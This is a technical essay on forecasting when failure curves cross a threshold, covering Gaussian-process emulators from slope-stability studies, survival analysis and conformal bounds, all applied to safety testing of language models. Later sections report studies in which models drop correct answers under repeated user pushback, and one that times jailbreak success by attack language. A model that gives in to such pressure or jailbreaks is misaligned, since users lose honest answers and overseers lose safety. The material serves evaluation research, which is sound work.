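
The variance formula assumes that the errors are small compared with the slope. Even in the independent case above, an exact calculation with normal errors gives an interval of 10 to 53 turns instead of 9 to 46. The difference becomes serious when $b$ might be zero.

If the standard error of $b$ is 0.5 instead of 0.1, with everything else the same and the errors still independent, the formula gives an interval of about 1 to 400 turns. The upper end is far too low, because there is a 2.3% chance that $b$ is zero or negative, in which case the failure rate never reaches 50%. The exact 95% interval runs from about turn 4 to beyond turn $10^{60}$, so it has no practical upper limit. With a slightly larger standard error, the upper end would be infinite.

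It is better to calculate, for any turn $T$, the probability that the curve has reached the threshold by then, which avoids dividing by $b$. In this example, that is the probability that $a + b\log T$ is at least 0, which is 50% at turn 20, 68% at turn 50, 76% at turn 100 and 87% at turn 1,000. A decision-maker can use these figures, which allow for the possibility that the model never crosses the threshold. For curves without such a simple form, the analyst can draw many complete curves from the emulator, record when each one crosses, and count those that don't.

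Either calculation needs the joint distribution of the curve parameters, so the analyst should emulate $a$ and $b$ together, using a multivariate GP that includes covariances between outputs, such as the kind in the MUCM toolkit. The emulator should also include the uncertainty in each run's fit, including the correlation between its errors in $a$ and $b$.

The alternative is to make the crossing time one of the parameters. With $\tau = \log t^*$ for a threshold of 50%, the same curve is

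$$\operatorname{logit} p(t) = b\,(\log t - \tau).$$

This is also an alignment model, in which $\tau$ shifts a common shape along the axis and $b$ stretches it. A GP fitted to $\tau$ gives the 50% crossing time and its uncertainty without any division. The crossing time for another threshold $c$ is $\tau + \operatorname{logit}(c)/b$, which again depends on the joint error in $\tau$ and $b$. Flat curves remain a problem, because $\tau$ is infinite for a run with no slope and very uncertain for a run that stopped well short of the threshold. If 50% is the only threshold that matters, the analyst has little reason to emulate $b$.

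## A study that forecast slope failure from 75 simulator runs

In *Bayesian Emulation of Geotechnical Deterioration Curves Using Quadratic and B-Spline Hierarchical Models*, Oakley, Svalova and colleagues used 75 simulator runs to predict how the slopes beside British roads and railways weaken over decades, and when they will collapse. Their curve emulator has the crossing time as one of its parameters, and it is the closest worked precedent for forecasting a language model's failure curve. The details below come from the July 2024 preprint. The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society: Series C* published the final version online in February 2026, and the data and code are available.

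### The slopes and the simulator

A cutting is an excavation that takes a road or railway through high ground, with a slope on each side. A slope's factor of safety is the available strength of its soil divided by the strength needed to keep the slope in place. At 1.5 the soil has 50% more strength than it needs, and at 1 the slope fails. In clay, the factor tends to fall over decades as wet and dry seasons weaken the soil. Forecasting when it will reach 1 is similar to forecasting when a language model's failure rate will cross a threshold, except that the factor of safety falls to its threshold instead of rising to it.

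*Emulating computer experiments of transport infrastructure slope stability using Gaussian processes* (2021), an earlier paper by the same team, emulated the failure time directly. The team later emulated the whole curve because the factor of safety doesn't fall in a straight line, and maintenance crews need to know how it falls to 1. Ground movement can force trains to slow long before a collapse, and how well repairs work depends partly on how far the slope has deteriorated.

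Their simulator has more than 40 settings. They varied five that earlier work had found important.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Height of the slope | 4 to 20 m |
| Angle | Steepness of the slope | 7.6° to 63.4° |
| Peak cohesion | The part of the clay's strength that doesn't depend on the pressure on it | 3 to 10 kPa |
| Peak friction angle | How quickly the strength grows with pressure | 18.5° to 25° |
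| Permeability | How easily water passes through the soil at a depth of 1 m | 0.145 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ m/s |

They chose the 75 combinations with a Latin hypercube. As Helm, Svalova and colleagues (2023) explain in *Emulating long-term weather-driven transportation earthworks deterioration models to support asset management*, this method divides each input's range into as many equal bins as there are runs, then draws values at random so that every bin is used exactly once. The 75 runs therefore try 75 different values of each input. A regular grid with only three values for each of the five inputs would take 3⁵ = 243 runs.

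Each run took between 75 minutes and 10 days, and the ensemble took about three months on ten machines. Calculating the factor of safety is slow, so the team recorded it only once per simulated year, at the wettest time, when slopes are weakest. Each run stopped when the slope failed or after 184 simulated years, roughly the age of the oldest railway cuttings between London and Bristol. Some runs reached that limit without a failure, so their failure times are censored.

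An emulator can only predict what the simulator would do. Helm and colleagues found that the simulator matched laboratory tests on London Clay and water pressures measured in a real highway cutting well. But they left out climate change, and under their worst-case soil properties, simulated slopes tended to fail well before the age that the line's real slopes have already reached. Even a perfect emulator would reproduce that error. Similarly, if a safety evaluation's simulated attacker behaves unlike real ones, an emulator of that evaluation would reproduce the resulting error.

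### A model with three levels

The first level describes a single run. For run $i$, the factor of safety in year $t$ is

$$\text{FoS}_i(t) = 1 + g(t;\theta_i) + \varepsilon_i(t), \qquad \varepsilon_i(t) \sim N(0, \sigma_i^2),$$

where $g$ is a smooth curve, $\theta_i$ is its list of parameters and $\varepsilon_i(t)$ is noise. The curve $g$ measures the margin above failure, so the slope fails when $g$ reaches zero. It may seem odd to include noise, since the simulator is deterministic. But the factor of safety goes up and down with each year's weather, and a smooth curve can't follow it. The noise term absorbs these fluctuations, along with anything else the curve misses.

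The second level connects the curves to the slopes. Each curve parameter, on a log scale, gets its own GP over the five inputs. For the failure time $\omega$, which is one of the parameters, this is

$$\log \omega \sim \text{GP}\bigl(\beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_5 z_5,\; \tau\, C(z,z')\bigr).$$

The inputs $z_1, \dots, z_5$ are rescaled to be comparable, and $C$ is a squared exponential correlation with a length scale $\delta_k$ for each input. The mean is an ordinary linear regression, so the GP models only how slopes depart from it. The full model also adds a small nugget to $C$ to keep the matrix calculations stable. The noise level $\sigma$ is also emulated, because some slopes respond to the weather more than others.

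The third level gives prior distributions to the $\beta$s, $\tau$ and the $\delta$s. To choose the main priors, Oakley and colleagues generated synthetic curves and checked that they looked plausible for slopes. For a slope with average inputs, about 10 m high at an angle of 20°, their 95% ranges were 1.38 to 3.66 for the initial factor of safety and 27 to 1,350 years for the time to failure. The second range is so wide that it hardly constrains the forecast.

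Because all three levels are fitted together, the fit for each slope also uses the runs of similar slopes. For a run that stopped at 184 years, those other runs give some information about what happens later. To predict a new slope, the emulator conditions each GP on the 75 training slopes, draws a value for every parameter and combines the values into a curve. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of curves.

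The parameters share one correlation function, much as the turns do in Gu and Berger's method, so the model needs only five length scales. Sharing the function means that a difference in height between two slopes has the same effect on the correlation between their failure times as on the correlation between their initial strengths. The model also treats the parameters as uncorrelated with each other a priori. This assumption caused serious problems in the earlier example, where the crossing time depended on both $a$ and $b$. It matters less here because the main crossing time is a single parameter.

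It still matters for any other threshold. Suppose an invented slope starts with a factor of safety of 1.5 and fails in year 100. The factor of safety reaches 1.1 in year 80 if it falls in a straight line, but in year 89 if it follows a parabola that starts flat and steepens. To forecast that date, the emulator has to get the failure time, the starting value and the shape of the curve all right.

### Two families of curve

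The simpler family is a quadratic. Write $s = t/\omega$ for the fraction of the slope's life that has passed. After some rearranging, the curve is

$$g(t) = (1-s)\bigl[\gamma_0(1-s) + 2\gamma_1 s\bigr], \qquad 0 \le s < 1.$$

$\gamma_0$ is the margin at the start, and $\gamma_1$ controls the shape. The margin falls in a straight line if $\gamma_1$ is half of $\gamma_0$, starts out level if the two are equal, and rises before it falls if $\gamma_1$ is larger.

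The factor $(1-s)$ makes the curve zero at $t = \omega$, whatever the other parameters are. For $\omega$ to be the failure time, the curve also mustn't reach zero any earlier. A negative $\gamma_1$ would make the part in square brackets zero before the end of the slope's life, but this can't happen if $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ are both positive. The researchers ensure that they are by emulating the logarithms of the parameters, since a GP can return any number and the exponential of any number is positive. This also keeps the failure time and the noise positive.

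A quadratic has trouble with slopes whose behaviour changes partway through. A deep, rotating failure may be developing at first, for example, until weathering near the surface makes a shallow landslide more likely. The second family therefore joins two quadratics at a point called a knot, with the same height and gradient on both sides. This is a quadratic B-spline with one interior knot, which the team fixed at $\omega/2$, halfway through the slope's life:

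$$g(t) = \begin{cases} \gamma_0(1-2s)^2 + 2\gamma_1 s(2-3s) + 2\gamma_2 s^2, & 0 \le s < \tfrac12,\\[4pt] 2(1-s)\bigl[\gamma_1(1-s) + \gamma_2(3s-1)\bigr], & \tfrac12 \le s < 1. \end{cases}$$

This requires one more shape parameter, $\gamma_2$. Positive coefficients again prevent an early crossing. The researchers also added a rule that the curve can't rise after the knot, because an old slope wouldn't regain much strength unless somebody reinforced it.

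Both families would need changes to suit a failure curve. A tester could let $g$ be the distance between the logit of the threshold and the logit of the failure rate, so that it starts positive and reaches zero at the crossing. As with $\tau$ earlier, this makes the crossing time a parameter for one threshold only. The positivity rule could also be a problem for a per-turn rate, which may cross the threshold and then fall back below it.

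### With or without the noise

Oakley and colleagues distinguish two forecasts of the failure time. The model failure time, $\omega$, is when the smooth curve reaches zero. The predicted failure time is the first year in which the curve plus its noise is zero or less. To get the predicted time, they simulate a noisy series for every draw of the parameters and record when each series first fails.

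The predicted time is usually earlier than $\omega$, because a bad year can make a slope fail while its average margin is still positive. The gap grows with the noise. Suppose a slope's average margin falls in a straight line from 0.5 to zero over 100 years, with independent noise added each year. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the median first failure comes 3 years before $\omega$. If the standard deviation is 0.1, which the researchers thought typical before seeing the data, the median first failure comes 29 years before $\omega$.

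The earlier date makes sense for a slope because a wet winter can make it fail. A language model doesn't become less safe when a batch of conversations happens to contain more failures, so the smooth curve's crossing time is usually the one to report.

If a family of curves has the wrong shape, it leaves larger errors. The fitting procedure treats these as noise, which makes the predicted failure time earlier and more spread out. This may partly explain why the B-spline generally gave narrower distributions of predicted failure time than the quadratic, and far narrower ones for some slopes.

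### How well the emulators did

Fitting took about 5 hours for the quadratic emulator and 33 hours for the B-spline on four processor cores. This is slow for a statistical model, but much less than the three months spent on the simulator.

To compare the two, the researchers used the squared error of the mean prediction and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the whole predicted distribution. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and $x$ is the value that occurred, then

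$$\text{CRPS}(F,x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(y) - \mathbf{1}\{y \ge x\}\bigr)^2\,dy.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \ge x\}$ is the distribution function of a perfect forecast, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. The score measures how far the forecast is from that ideal, so lower is better. It is in the same units as the quantity itself, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, as *The Continuous Rank Probability Score of a Generalized Beta-Prime Distribution* (2026) notes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) includes the CRPS among the strictly proper scores, under which forecasters do best on average only by stating the distribution they believe.

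Suppose the true factor of safety is 1.3 and three forecasters each give a normal distribution centred on 1.4, so all three have the same squared error. Their CRPS differs because their standard deviations differ. The forecaster with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.060, the one who was far too sure, with 0.01, scores 0.094, and the one who hedged, with 0.5, scores 0.125.

The B-spline did as well as or better than the quadratic on most of the training runs, by both measures. The preprint's main text shows nine runs in detail. The two emulators were about equal on three, and the B-spline was better on six, including a slope that stayed stable for 75 to 100 years and then declined rapidly. This is not very surprising, because joining two quadratics gives a more flexible curve, and flexible curves tend to fit their own training data better.

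The 20 held-out runs are a fairer test, because the emulators had to predict those curves from the five inputs alone. The mean predictions were close to the simulator for most slopes, and the two families had similar squared errors on most of them. The preprint singles out three slopes where the B-spline followed the average path more closely and two where the quadratic did. The B-spline's 95% intervals were usually narrower, except for slopes that failed within about ten years.

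Two held-out slopes had much wider intervals than the rest. Both started with a high factor of safety, gained strength, and levelled off above their starting value, where they remained after 184 years. The mean predictions for both were still very close to the simulator's output. An emulator should give wider intervals for unusual cases, but two slopes are not much evidence that this one does so reliably.

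Another held-out slope was stable at first, then deteriorated suddenly, then partly recovered. For about the first 100 simulated years, most of its values fell outside the quadratic's intervals. The B-spline's intervals were wider on this slope and contained all of them. The quadratic's overconfidence here could not have been detected from its small squared errors on other slopes.

These scores apply to the factor of safety at each time point. The preprint gives no score for the failure times and only plots the forecast distributions for the training runs against the true dates, where those exist. It also doesn't report the overall share of held-out values that fell inside the 95% intervals. Anyone using the method to forecast crossing times would need both numbers, preferably for held-out runs.

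### Two solutions for one slope, and slopes left out

The researchers fitted the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples possible parameter values and draws the more probable ones more often. They ran four chains of samples. For most slopes the chains gave similar results, but under the B-spline some slopes had multimodal posteriors, meaning that two separate sets of parameter values each fit the data reasonably well. The preprint shows three examples, all of slopes that stayed fairly stable and then declined quickly.

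The chains moved back and forth between the two solutions in one of the three cases, but stayed wherever they had settled in the other two. When chains don't move between solutions, the share of draws at each one depends on where the chains began as well as on how probable the solution is. If the two solutions imply different failure times, the forecast will weight those times wrongly. Oakley and colleagues suggest that penalizing curves that rise at the start might remove one of the solutions.

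They also trained only on series with at least four measurements, since the B-spline has too many parameters to fit to fewer. This leaves out the slopes that failed almost immediately. They argue that this shouldn't matter in practice, because engineers build earthworks to last for decades. It would matter a lot for language models, because a model that fails in the first three turns would drop out of the ensemble, and an emulator trained on the remaining runs would underestimate how quickly similar models fail. Testers could reduce the problem by continuing to measure after the crossing, which is easier with a chatbot than with a slope.

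### Run 1

One of the training slopes, run 1, was low and gentle. Its factor of safety declined for the first 50 to 75 years, then stayed level until the simulation ended at 184 years. The B-spline emulator nevertheless forecast that the slope would fail in year 318, with a 95% interval of 295 to 347. That interval begins 111 years after the last data point and is only 52 years wide.

(The preprint's conclusion describes run 1 differently, as levelling off for about 20 years from year 40 and then deteriorating to failure. That doesn't fit the account in its results section, or the remark in both places that the slope could have remained stable long after year 184.)

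The researchers attribute the forecast to the knot, which they had fixed at half the failure time. The formula makes it possible to see how this works. Consider the simplest curve with a plateau, one that is exactly level at the knot. Let $k = \omega/2$ be the time of the knot and $P$ the margin there. Being level at the knot requires $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = P$, and the B-spline then reduces to

$$g(t) = \begin{cases} P + (\gamma_0 - P)\left(1 - \dfrac{t}{k}\right)^2, & t < k,\\[10pt] P\left[1 - \left(\dfrac{t}{k} - 1\right)^2\right], & k \le t < 2k. \end{cases}$$

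The slope's margin settles from its initial value to $P$ during the first half of the slope's life, then falls to zero during the second half. Under the formula, this decline must start at $k$ and end at $2k$, so a curve that levels off at year 159 must reach zero at year 318.

That explains why there is a date, but the narrow interval needs a further step. Two features of the data limit where the knot can be:

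- If failure came at year 250, the knot would be at year 125, and the slope would already have lost 22% of its plateau margin by year 184. The data show no such decline, so they push the failure time later.
- If failure came at year 450, the knot would be at year 225, and at year 75 the slope would still have 44% of its initial decline to go. The data had more or less levelled off by then, so they pull the failure time earlier.

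A failure time of 318 is a compromise. By year 184, the curve has lost only 2.5% of its plateau margin, which is hard to see among the yearly fluctuations. At year 75, it has 28% of the initial decline left. The formula doubles the knot to get the failure date, so halving the reported interval puts the knot between about years 148 and 174, well inside the period the simulator covered. The data locate the knot fairly precisely.

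So the forecast depends on when the slope stopped weakening, and on the assumption that whatever happens next takes just as long. Nothing in the simulator supports that assumption, and it doesn't come from the prior on the failure time, which allowed anything from 27 to 1,350 years for an average slope. Nobody ran the simulator past year 184, so the slope might fail around year 318, but the interval is very misleading about how much anyone knows.

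Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. If the simulation had continued to year 300 with the plateau intact, the fitted knot would presumably have moved later, and so would the predicted failure date. At every stage, the emulator would have predicted a collapse some decades away with a fairly narrow margin of error.

The accuracy scores didn't reveal the problem. Run 1 was one of the slopes where the B-spline clearly beat the quadratic on both squared error and CRPS, because it matched the decline and the plateau much better. Those scores cover only the years with data, so they can't be used to distinguish a sensible extrapolation from an arbitrary one when both follow the same path up to year 184.

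Oakley and colleagues propose emulating the position of the knot as a separate parameter, which they had avoided because 75 runs seemed too few. To see what difference this would make, leave the knot at year 159 and let the failure time vary. After the knot, the curve is then

$$g(t) = P\left[1 - \left(\frac{t-k}{\omega-k}\right)^2\right].$$

If the slope were going to fail in year 318, it would have lost 2.5% of its plateau margin by year 184. The loss would be 0.5% for failure in year 500 and 0.1% for failure in year 1,000. The data could hardly distinguish these cases, so the upper end of the interval would depend mostly on the prior and on how similar slopes had behaved, and it would probably be centuries later. This forecast would be less useful to a maintenance engineer, but it would represent the uncertainty much better.

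Even with a free knot, every curve in the family eventually reaches zero. The emulator can predict failure in the very distant future, but it can't assign any probability to a slope never failing. A tester could easily build in the same assumption without noticing. The curve $\operatorname{logit} p(t) = a + b\log t$ from the earlier example reaches every threshold below 100% if $b$ is positive, and a tester who expects pressure to make models less safe would naturally force $b$ to be positive. The forecast would then include a crossing time for 50%, with an interval around it, even for a model whose failure rate had settled at 30%.

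## The case for predicting the crossing time directly

The misleading forecast for run 1 came from an assumption about the shape of the curve. Someone who wants only the crossing time can avoid that assumption by recording it for each run and fitting a single GP to those values. They don't have to choose basis curves, place a knot or estimate how the errors in several curve parameters are related. It also doesn't matter whether the curve was straight, bent or jagged before it reached the threshold.

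The slope team had already run into trouble with curve shapes before they tried B-splines. Svalova, Helm and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian emulation of computer experiments of infrastructure slope stability models*, emulated both the failure time and the factor of safety from the same 76 runs. For the factor of safety, they assumed that its exponential falls in a straight line:

$$\exp\{\text{FoS}(t)\} = e + \alpha - \gamma t + \text{noise}.$$

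The slope then fails at $t = \alpha/\gamma$. The curve described most of the runs they plotted reasonably well, but they suspected that it didn't bend enough for one run, and planned to try other families of curves. Their emulator of the failure time didn't need a family of curves, and it could include slopes that failed almost immediately. The curve model left those slopes out because they had fewer than three measurements.

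### A GP fitted to failure dates

The failure-time emulator comes from *Emulating computer experiments of transport infrastructure slope stability using Gaussian processes*. Its five inputs were the same ones the team later used for the curves. The team generated five Latin hypercubes and kept the one whose two closest points were farthest apart.

They still had to choose how to model the failure time's dependence on the inputs. They emulated its square root because that gave the lowest squared error on a set of validation runs. A cube root also looked plausible, but it overpredicted the longest failure times. They also needed a mean function that was linear in the inputs. With a constant mean, the predicted failure time rose with the slope's angle in some ranges and fell in others, which they considered unrealistic.

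Of the 76 runs, 50 ended in failure and 26 reached the 184-year limit. Leaving out those 26 would have removed a third of the ensemble, including all of its most durable slopes. The team instead treated each missing date as an unknown and estimated it along with the GP's parameters. If $\mathbf{z}_o$ holds the square roots of the observed failure times and $\mathbf{z}_c$ those of the missing ones, then

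$$\mathbf{z}_c \mid \mathbf{z}_o \sim N(\mathbf{m}_c, V_c), \quad \text{restricted to values above } \sqrt{184} \approx 13.6.$$

The mean $\mathbf{m}_c$ and covariance $V_c$ come from applying the usual GP formulas to the slopes that failed. The restriction adds the one thing known about each censored slope, that it lasted at least 184 years. For example, suppose the prediction based on similar slopes is that the square root of the failure time has mean 13 and standard deviation 3, which puts the median failure in year 169. Ruling out failure before year 184 moves the median to about year 237.

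The direct method's estimated dates were quite precise for some censored slopes but very uncertain for those with the longest predicted lifetimes, including run 1. If the two studies number their runs in the same way, the curve emulator gave a very narrow interval for this same slope.

The emulator's overall accuracy is less clear. The article gives no average error in years for unseen slopes, and the team used its validation runs to choose the transformation and the kernel, so the score for the chosen combination probably overstates its accuracy a little. The team also compared its forecasts with an appraisal by Network Rail and the engineering firm Mott MacDonald. The emulator predicted lifetimes of 50 years or less for slopes that the appraisal rated as having high failure potential, and 150 years or more for those rated low. The two methods therefore agree about which slopes are risky,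 but this comparison doesn't test the predicted dates.

The emulator took three to four hours to map 900 combinations of height and angle, which would have taken years with the simulator. Its uncertainty grew rapidly for slopes unlike those in the ensemble, as it should.

Like the slope curves, the imputation assumes that every run eventually crosses the threshold, which may not hold for language models. Their crossing dates would also be less reliable. The slope simulation stops when the slope fails, but a tester has to estimate when a noisy failure rate crossed the threshold. The tester would have to smooth each run's curve first, which requires some of the assumptions that the direct approach was supposed to avoid.

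### When farming reached each site

Baggaley, Sarson and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian inference for a wavefront model of the Neolithisation of Europe*, estimated how fast farming spread from the Near East, using 302 radiocarbon dates from southern and western Europe. The usual simulator calculates the population density at every point on a map at every time step, and a run takes about 24 hours on a computer cluster. The team needed only the date when farmers first arrived at each site, so they wrote a simulator that follows just the advancing edge of the population and takes about 10 seconds on one processor. Over a period of roughly 5,000 years, its arrival dates were usually within 50 years of the full simulator's and never more than about 120 years away.

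Even 10 seconds was too slow for their statistical method, which needs a very large number of runs. So they used GPs to emulate the arrival time at each site as a function of three speeds: the general rate of spread, the extra speed along coasts, and the extra speed along the Danube and Rhine. They didn't need a population curve for each site, which saved computation in both the simulator and the emulator. A safety tester could similarly save computation by ending each conversation at its first failure.

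### What a single date leaves out

The slope team later moved from predicting failure dates to predicting deterioration curves because a date doesn't show how a slope declines before it fails. *Bayesian Emulation of Geotechnical Deterioration Curves Using Quadratic and B-Spline Hierarchical Models* adds that curves help engineers estimate what share of their slopes will be affected at a given time.

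Changing the threshold from 50% to 30% would require a second GP. This would take almost no extra work if the tester kept the measured rates, but the two GPs' predictions could be inconsistent. For example, they might predict the 30% crossing at turn 12 and the 50% crossing at turn 15, each with a standard deviation of 4 turns. If the tester samples from them independently, a rising curve will reach 50% before 30% in about three out of ten samples.

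Widjiantoro, Indriawati and colleagues (2026) forecast faults in electric motors in *From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability*. They warn that a single estimated date may hide how much the crossing time could vary, especially in long forecasts. A GP avoids this by giving a distribution. The paper also distinguishes the date when damage reaches a set level from the chance of surviving until a given time, which it models with hazard and lifetime models. These come from survival analysis, which also deals with much of the threshold problem.

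### Survival analysis and the censored likelihood

Survival analysis describes the time of first failure, $T$, with the survival function $S(t) = 1 - F(t)$, the probability of getting past turn $t$ without a failure.

To fail for the first time at turn $t$, a conversation has to survive $t-1$ turns and then fail, which has probability $S(t-1)\,h(t)$, where $h$ is the hazard defined earlier. If the conversation is still safe when the test ends after turn $t$, the tester knows only that $T > t$, which has probability $S(t)$. The censored likelihood multiplies the right term for each conversation:

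$$L = \prod_{i} \bigl[S(t_i - 1)\,h(t_i)\bigr]^{\delta_i}\,\bigl[S(t_i)\bigr]^{1-\delta_i}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the last turn observed in conversation $i$, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if the conversation ended in failure and 0 if it was censored. An invented example has three conversations and a hazard $h$ that is the same at every turn.

| Conversation | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Failed at turn 3 | $(1-h)^2\,h$ |
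| B | Failed at turn 5 | $(1-h)^4\,h$ |
| C | Still safe after turn 8, when the test ended | $(1-h)^8$ |

The product is $h^2(1-h)^{14}$, which is largest at $h = 2/16$, or 12.5%, the number of failures divided by the number of turns when a first failure could have happened. At that hazard, the cumulative failure probability reaches 50% at turn 6. Dropping conversation C would double the hazard to 25% and move the crossing up to turn 3. Counting C as a failure at turn 8 would give a hazard of about 19% and a crossing at turn 4.

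Stopping each conversation at the first failure could also reduce testing. With the constant hazard of 12.5% in the example, conversations would last 8 turns on average, compared with the 51 replies in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations.

The likelihood is valid only if the reason for stopping a conversation is unrelated to how close it was to failing. If a tester stopped whenever the model showed signs of failing, the estimated hazard would be too low.

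In practice, the hazard varies with the turn and with covariates, which are measured features of the conversation such as the model or the subject. Two common ways to include covariates $x$ are

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta^{\top}x} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log T = \theta^{\top}x + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

The Cox proportional hazards model, on the left, multiplies a baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ by the same factor at every turn. The accelerated failure time (AFT) model, on the right, stretches or shrinks the time to failure, so a covariate with a factor of 0.5 halves the median time.

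A fitted survival model gives crossing times for every threshold, as long as the failure curve is cumulative. One popular AFT model uses the Weibull distribution, for which $S(t) = \exp\{-(t/\lambda)^k\}$. Setting $F(t) = c$ gives

$$t_c = \lambda\,\bigl[-\log(1-c)\bigr]^{1/k}.$$

With $\lambda = 10$ and $k = 1.5$, the cumulative probability reaches 30% at about turn 5, 50% at turn 8 and 90% at turn 17. The objection about changing the threshold therefore applies only to the per-turn failure rate, which also depends on what happens after the first failure.

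### When models give up a correct answer

Li and colleagues applied these methods to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They used 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and kept the conversations in which the model's initial answer was correct. The user then pushed back with up to eight standard follow-ups, such as asking whether the model was sure, claiming to be an expert or insulting it. The event they timed was the model's first wrong answer.

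The dataset has 36,951 turns, so it covers at least 4,100 conversations. The covariates included the model, subject, difficulty and length of each message. Three more covariates measured semantic drift, or change in meaning, from one user message to the next, from the conversation so far to the new message, and in total since the start.

The researchers trained on 80% of the conversations and tested on the rest. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of conversations that a model ranks in the right order. The Brier score is the squared difference between a predicted survival probability and the actual outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure), averaged here over conversations and turns.

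| Type of model | Concordance (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AFT, six versions | 0.869 to 0.874 | 0.175 to 0.187 |
| Cox, two versions | 0.861 to 0.868 | 0.343 to 0.344 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The AFT models did best on both measures, and the Weibull version that let drift affect each language model differently had the lowest Brier score. The Cox model ranked conversations well, but its probabilities scored worse than always predicting a 50% chance of survival, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. Li and colleagues point out that the effect of drift changed from turn to turn, which violates the Cox model's main assumption.

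Some of the AFT results look too good. One version had a Brier score of 0.000 at turn 8, which would mean almost perfect predictions. This may be partly because the models' covariates summarized each whole conversation. A conversation that failed at turn 2 had little time to accumulate drift, so its total drift partly reveals when it ended. The scoring may also have mishandled conversations that were still correct at turn 8. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence that AFT models would be much better at forecasting live conversations.

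Abrupt changes in meaning between consecutive user messages raised the hazard most. In the Cox model, each unit of this drift multiplied GPT-4o's estimated hazard by about 4.7. But the user messages came from only eight templates, two of which suggested a specific wrong answer, so some of this effect may come from the wording of particular templates.

Total drift seemed to protect the models, which Li and colleagues interpret as adaptation. They say the AFT results confirm this, but those results are the most affected by the problem with whole-conversation summaries. Their interpretation is also hard to reconcile with their finding that the quarter of conversations with the most total drift had a median survival of only 4.2 turns.

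They also tested a warning system that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns. It warned before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, with a median lead of two turns, and raised false alarms in 19% of the 52 that didn't. A simple limit on drift did worse, warning before 62% of failures and raising false alarms in 32% of the other conversations. It isn't clear how the researchers chose these 140 conversations, since a fifth of the dataset should contain more than 800.

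A wrong answer about chemistry or law is different from a harmful one. Safety training specifically targets harmful requests, and there is no reason to assume that harmful answers depend on the same covariates as wrong answers or arrive at the same rate. The fitted models also represent each language model by a label, so they can't estimate results for a tenth model. A GP could if its inputs described how the language models differ, such as by size and type of safety training.

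Talokar and colleagues use a harmful event, the first successful jailbreak of an AI agent, and measure time in attack plans tried. Their Cox model estimates how the attack's language affects the hazard:

$$h_i(s \mid x) = h_{0,i}(s)\,e^{\beta^{\top}x}.$$

Each harmful task $i$ has its own baseline hazard $h_{0,i}$, while all tasks share $\beta$. This keeps differences in task difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of language. For example, if a language had a hazard ratio of 1.5 relative to English, an attack plan with a 10% chance of success in English would have a 15% chance in that language, and one with a 40% chance would have a 60% chance.

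### A lower bound on the first unsafe answer

Every method so far depends on a statistical model that could be wrong. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, use conformal prediction, which corrects a model's forecasts with held-out data and doesn't assume the model is right. For each prompt $X$, they want a number of generations $\hat L(X)$ such that

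$$\Pr\bigl(T \ge \hat L(X)\bigr) \ge 90\%,$$

where $T$ is the number of the first unsafe generation. They start by training a model to predict, from the text of a prompt, the probability $p$ that a single response will be unsafe. If responses are independent, the $\tau$-quantile of $T$ is

$$q_\tau = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\tau)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $\tau = 10\%$, this gives 106. If the prediction of $p$ is right, there is a 90% chance that the first 105 responses will all be safe.

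The prediction may be wrong, so the researchers test it on calibration prompts that the model hasn't seen. If, for example, 16% of those prompts produce an unsafe response before $q_{10\%}$, the bounds are too high, and the researchers lower $\tau$ until the estimated share of early failures is no more than 10%.

This check is expensive because a tester may need 105 safe responses to confirm a bound of 106. Stopping after 50 safe responses would waste them, since the bound could still turn out to be right or wrong. Davidov and colleagues therefore either test a prompt up to a chosen limit, stopping early only if an unsafe response appears, or don't test it at all. They test prompt $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and give it a weight of $1/\pi_i$ to make up for similar prompts they skipped. The estimated share of early failures among $n$ calibration prompts is

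$$\hat\alpha(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{tested}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}\,\mathbf{1}\{T_i < q_\tau(X_i)\}.$$

Large weights make this estimate noisy. To make the average weight as small as the budget allows, they set $\pi_i$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f_i}$, where $f_i$ is the number of generations a full test of the prompt may need, and cap it at 1. Suppose two prompts need 100 and 400 generations and the tester can run 150 on average. The best probabilities are 50% and 25%, which give weights of 2 and 4, an average of 3. Testing both with the same probability, or using the same expected number of generations on each, would give an average of 3.33.

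The tester has to set these limits before seeing any responses. Giving a prompt extra attempts because its early responses looked suspicious would invalidate the guarantee.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, on 99,442 half-sentences for it to complete. An automatic classifier labelled each completion as toxic or not. With average calibration budgets from 10 to 1,200 generations per prompt, the bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts, and they became higher, and so more useful, as the budget grew. Without calibration, the bounds were lower than necessary. A simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

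Those budgets don't include the training data. The researchers generated 500 responses for each of about 50,000 training prompts, which made up roughly 25 million of the experiment's 30 million responses. Generating that many would be impossible for most evaluations with long conversations.

### What the guarantee covers

The formal guarantee is somewhat weaker than 90%. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data used to build the bounds, the coverage is at least

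$$90\% - \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2 + 5}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest possible weight. The Llama experiment had $\gamma = 2$ and about 20,000 calibration prompts. For $\delta = 5\%$, the guaranteed coverage is therefore about 86%. With 200 calibration prompts, it would be only 46%. Actual coverage could be much better than this, but the tester would have no proof of it.

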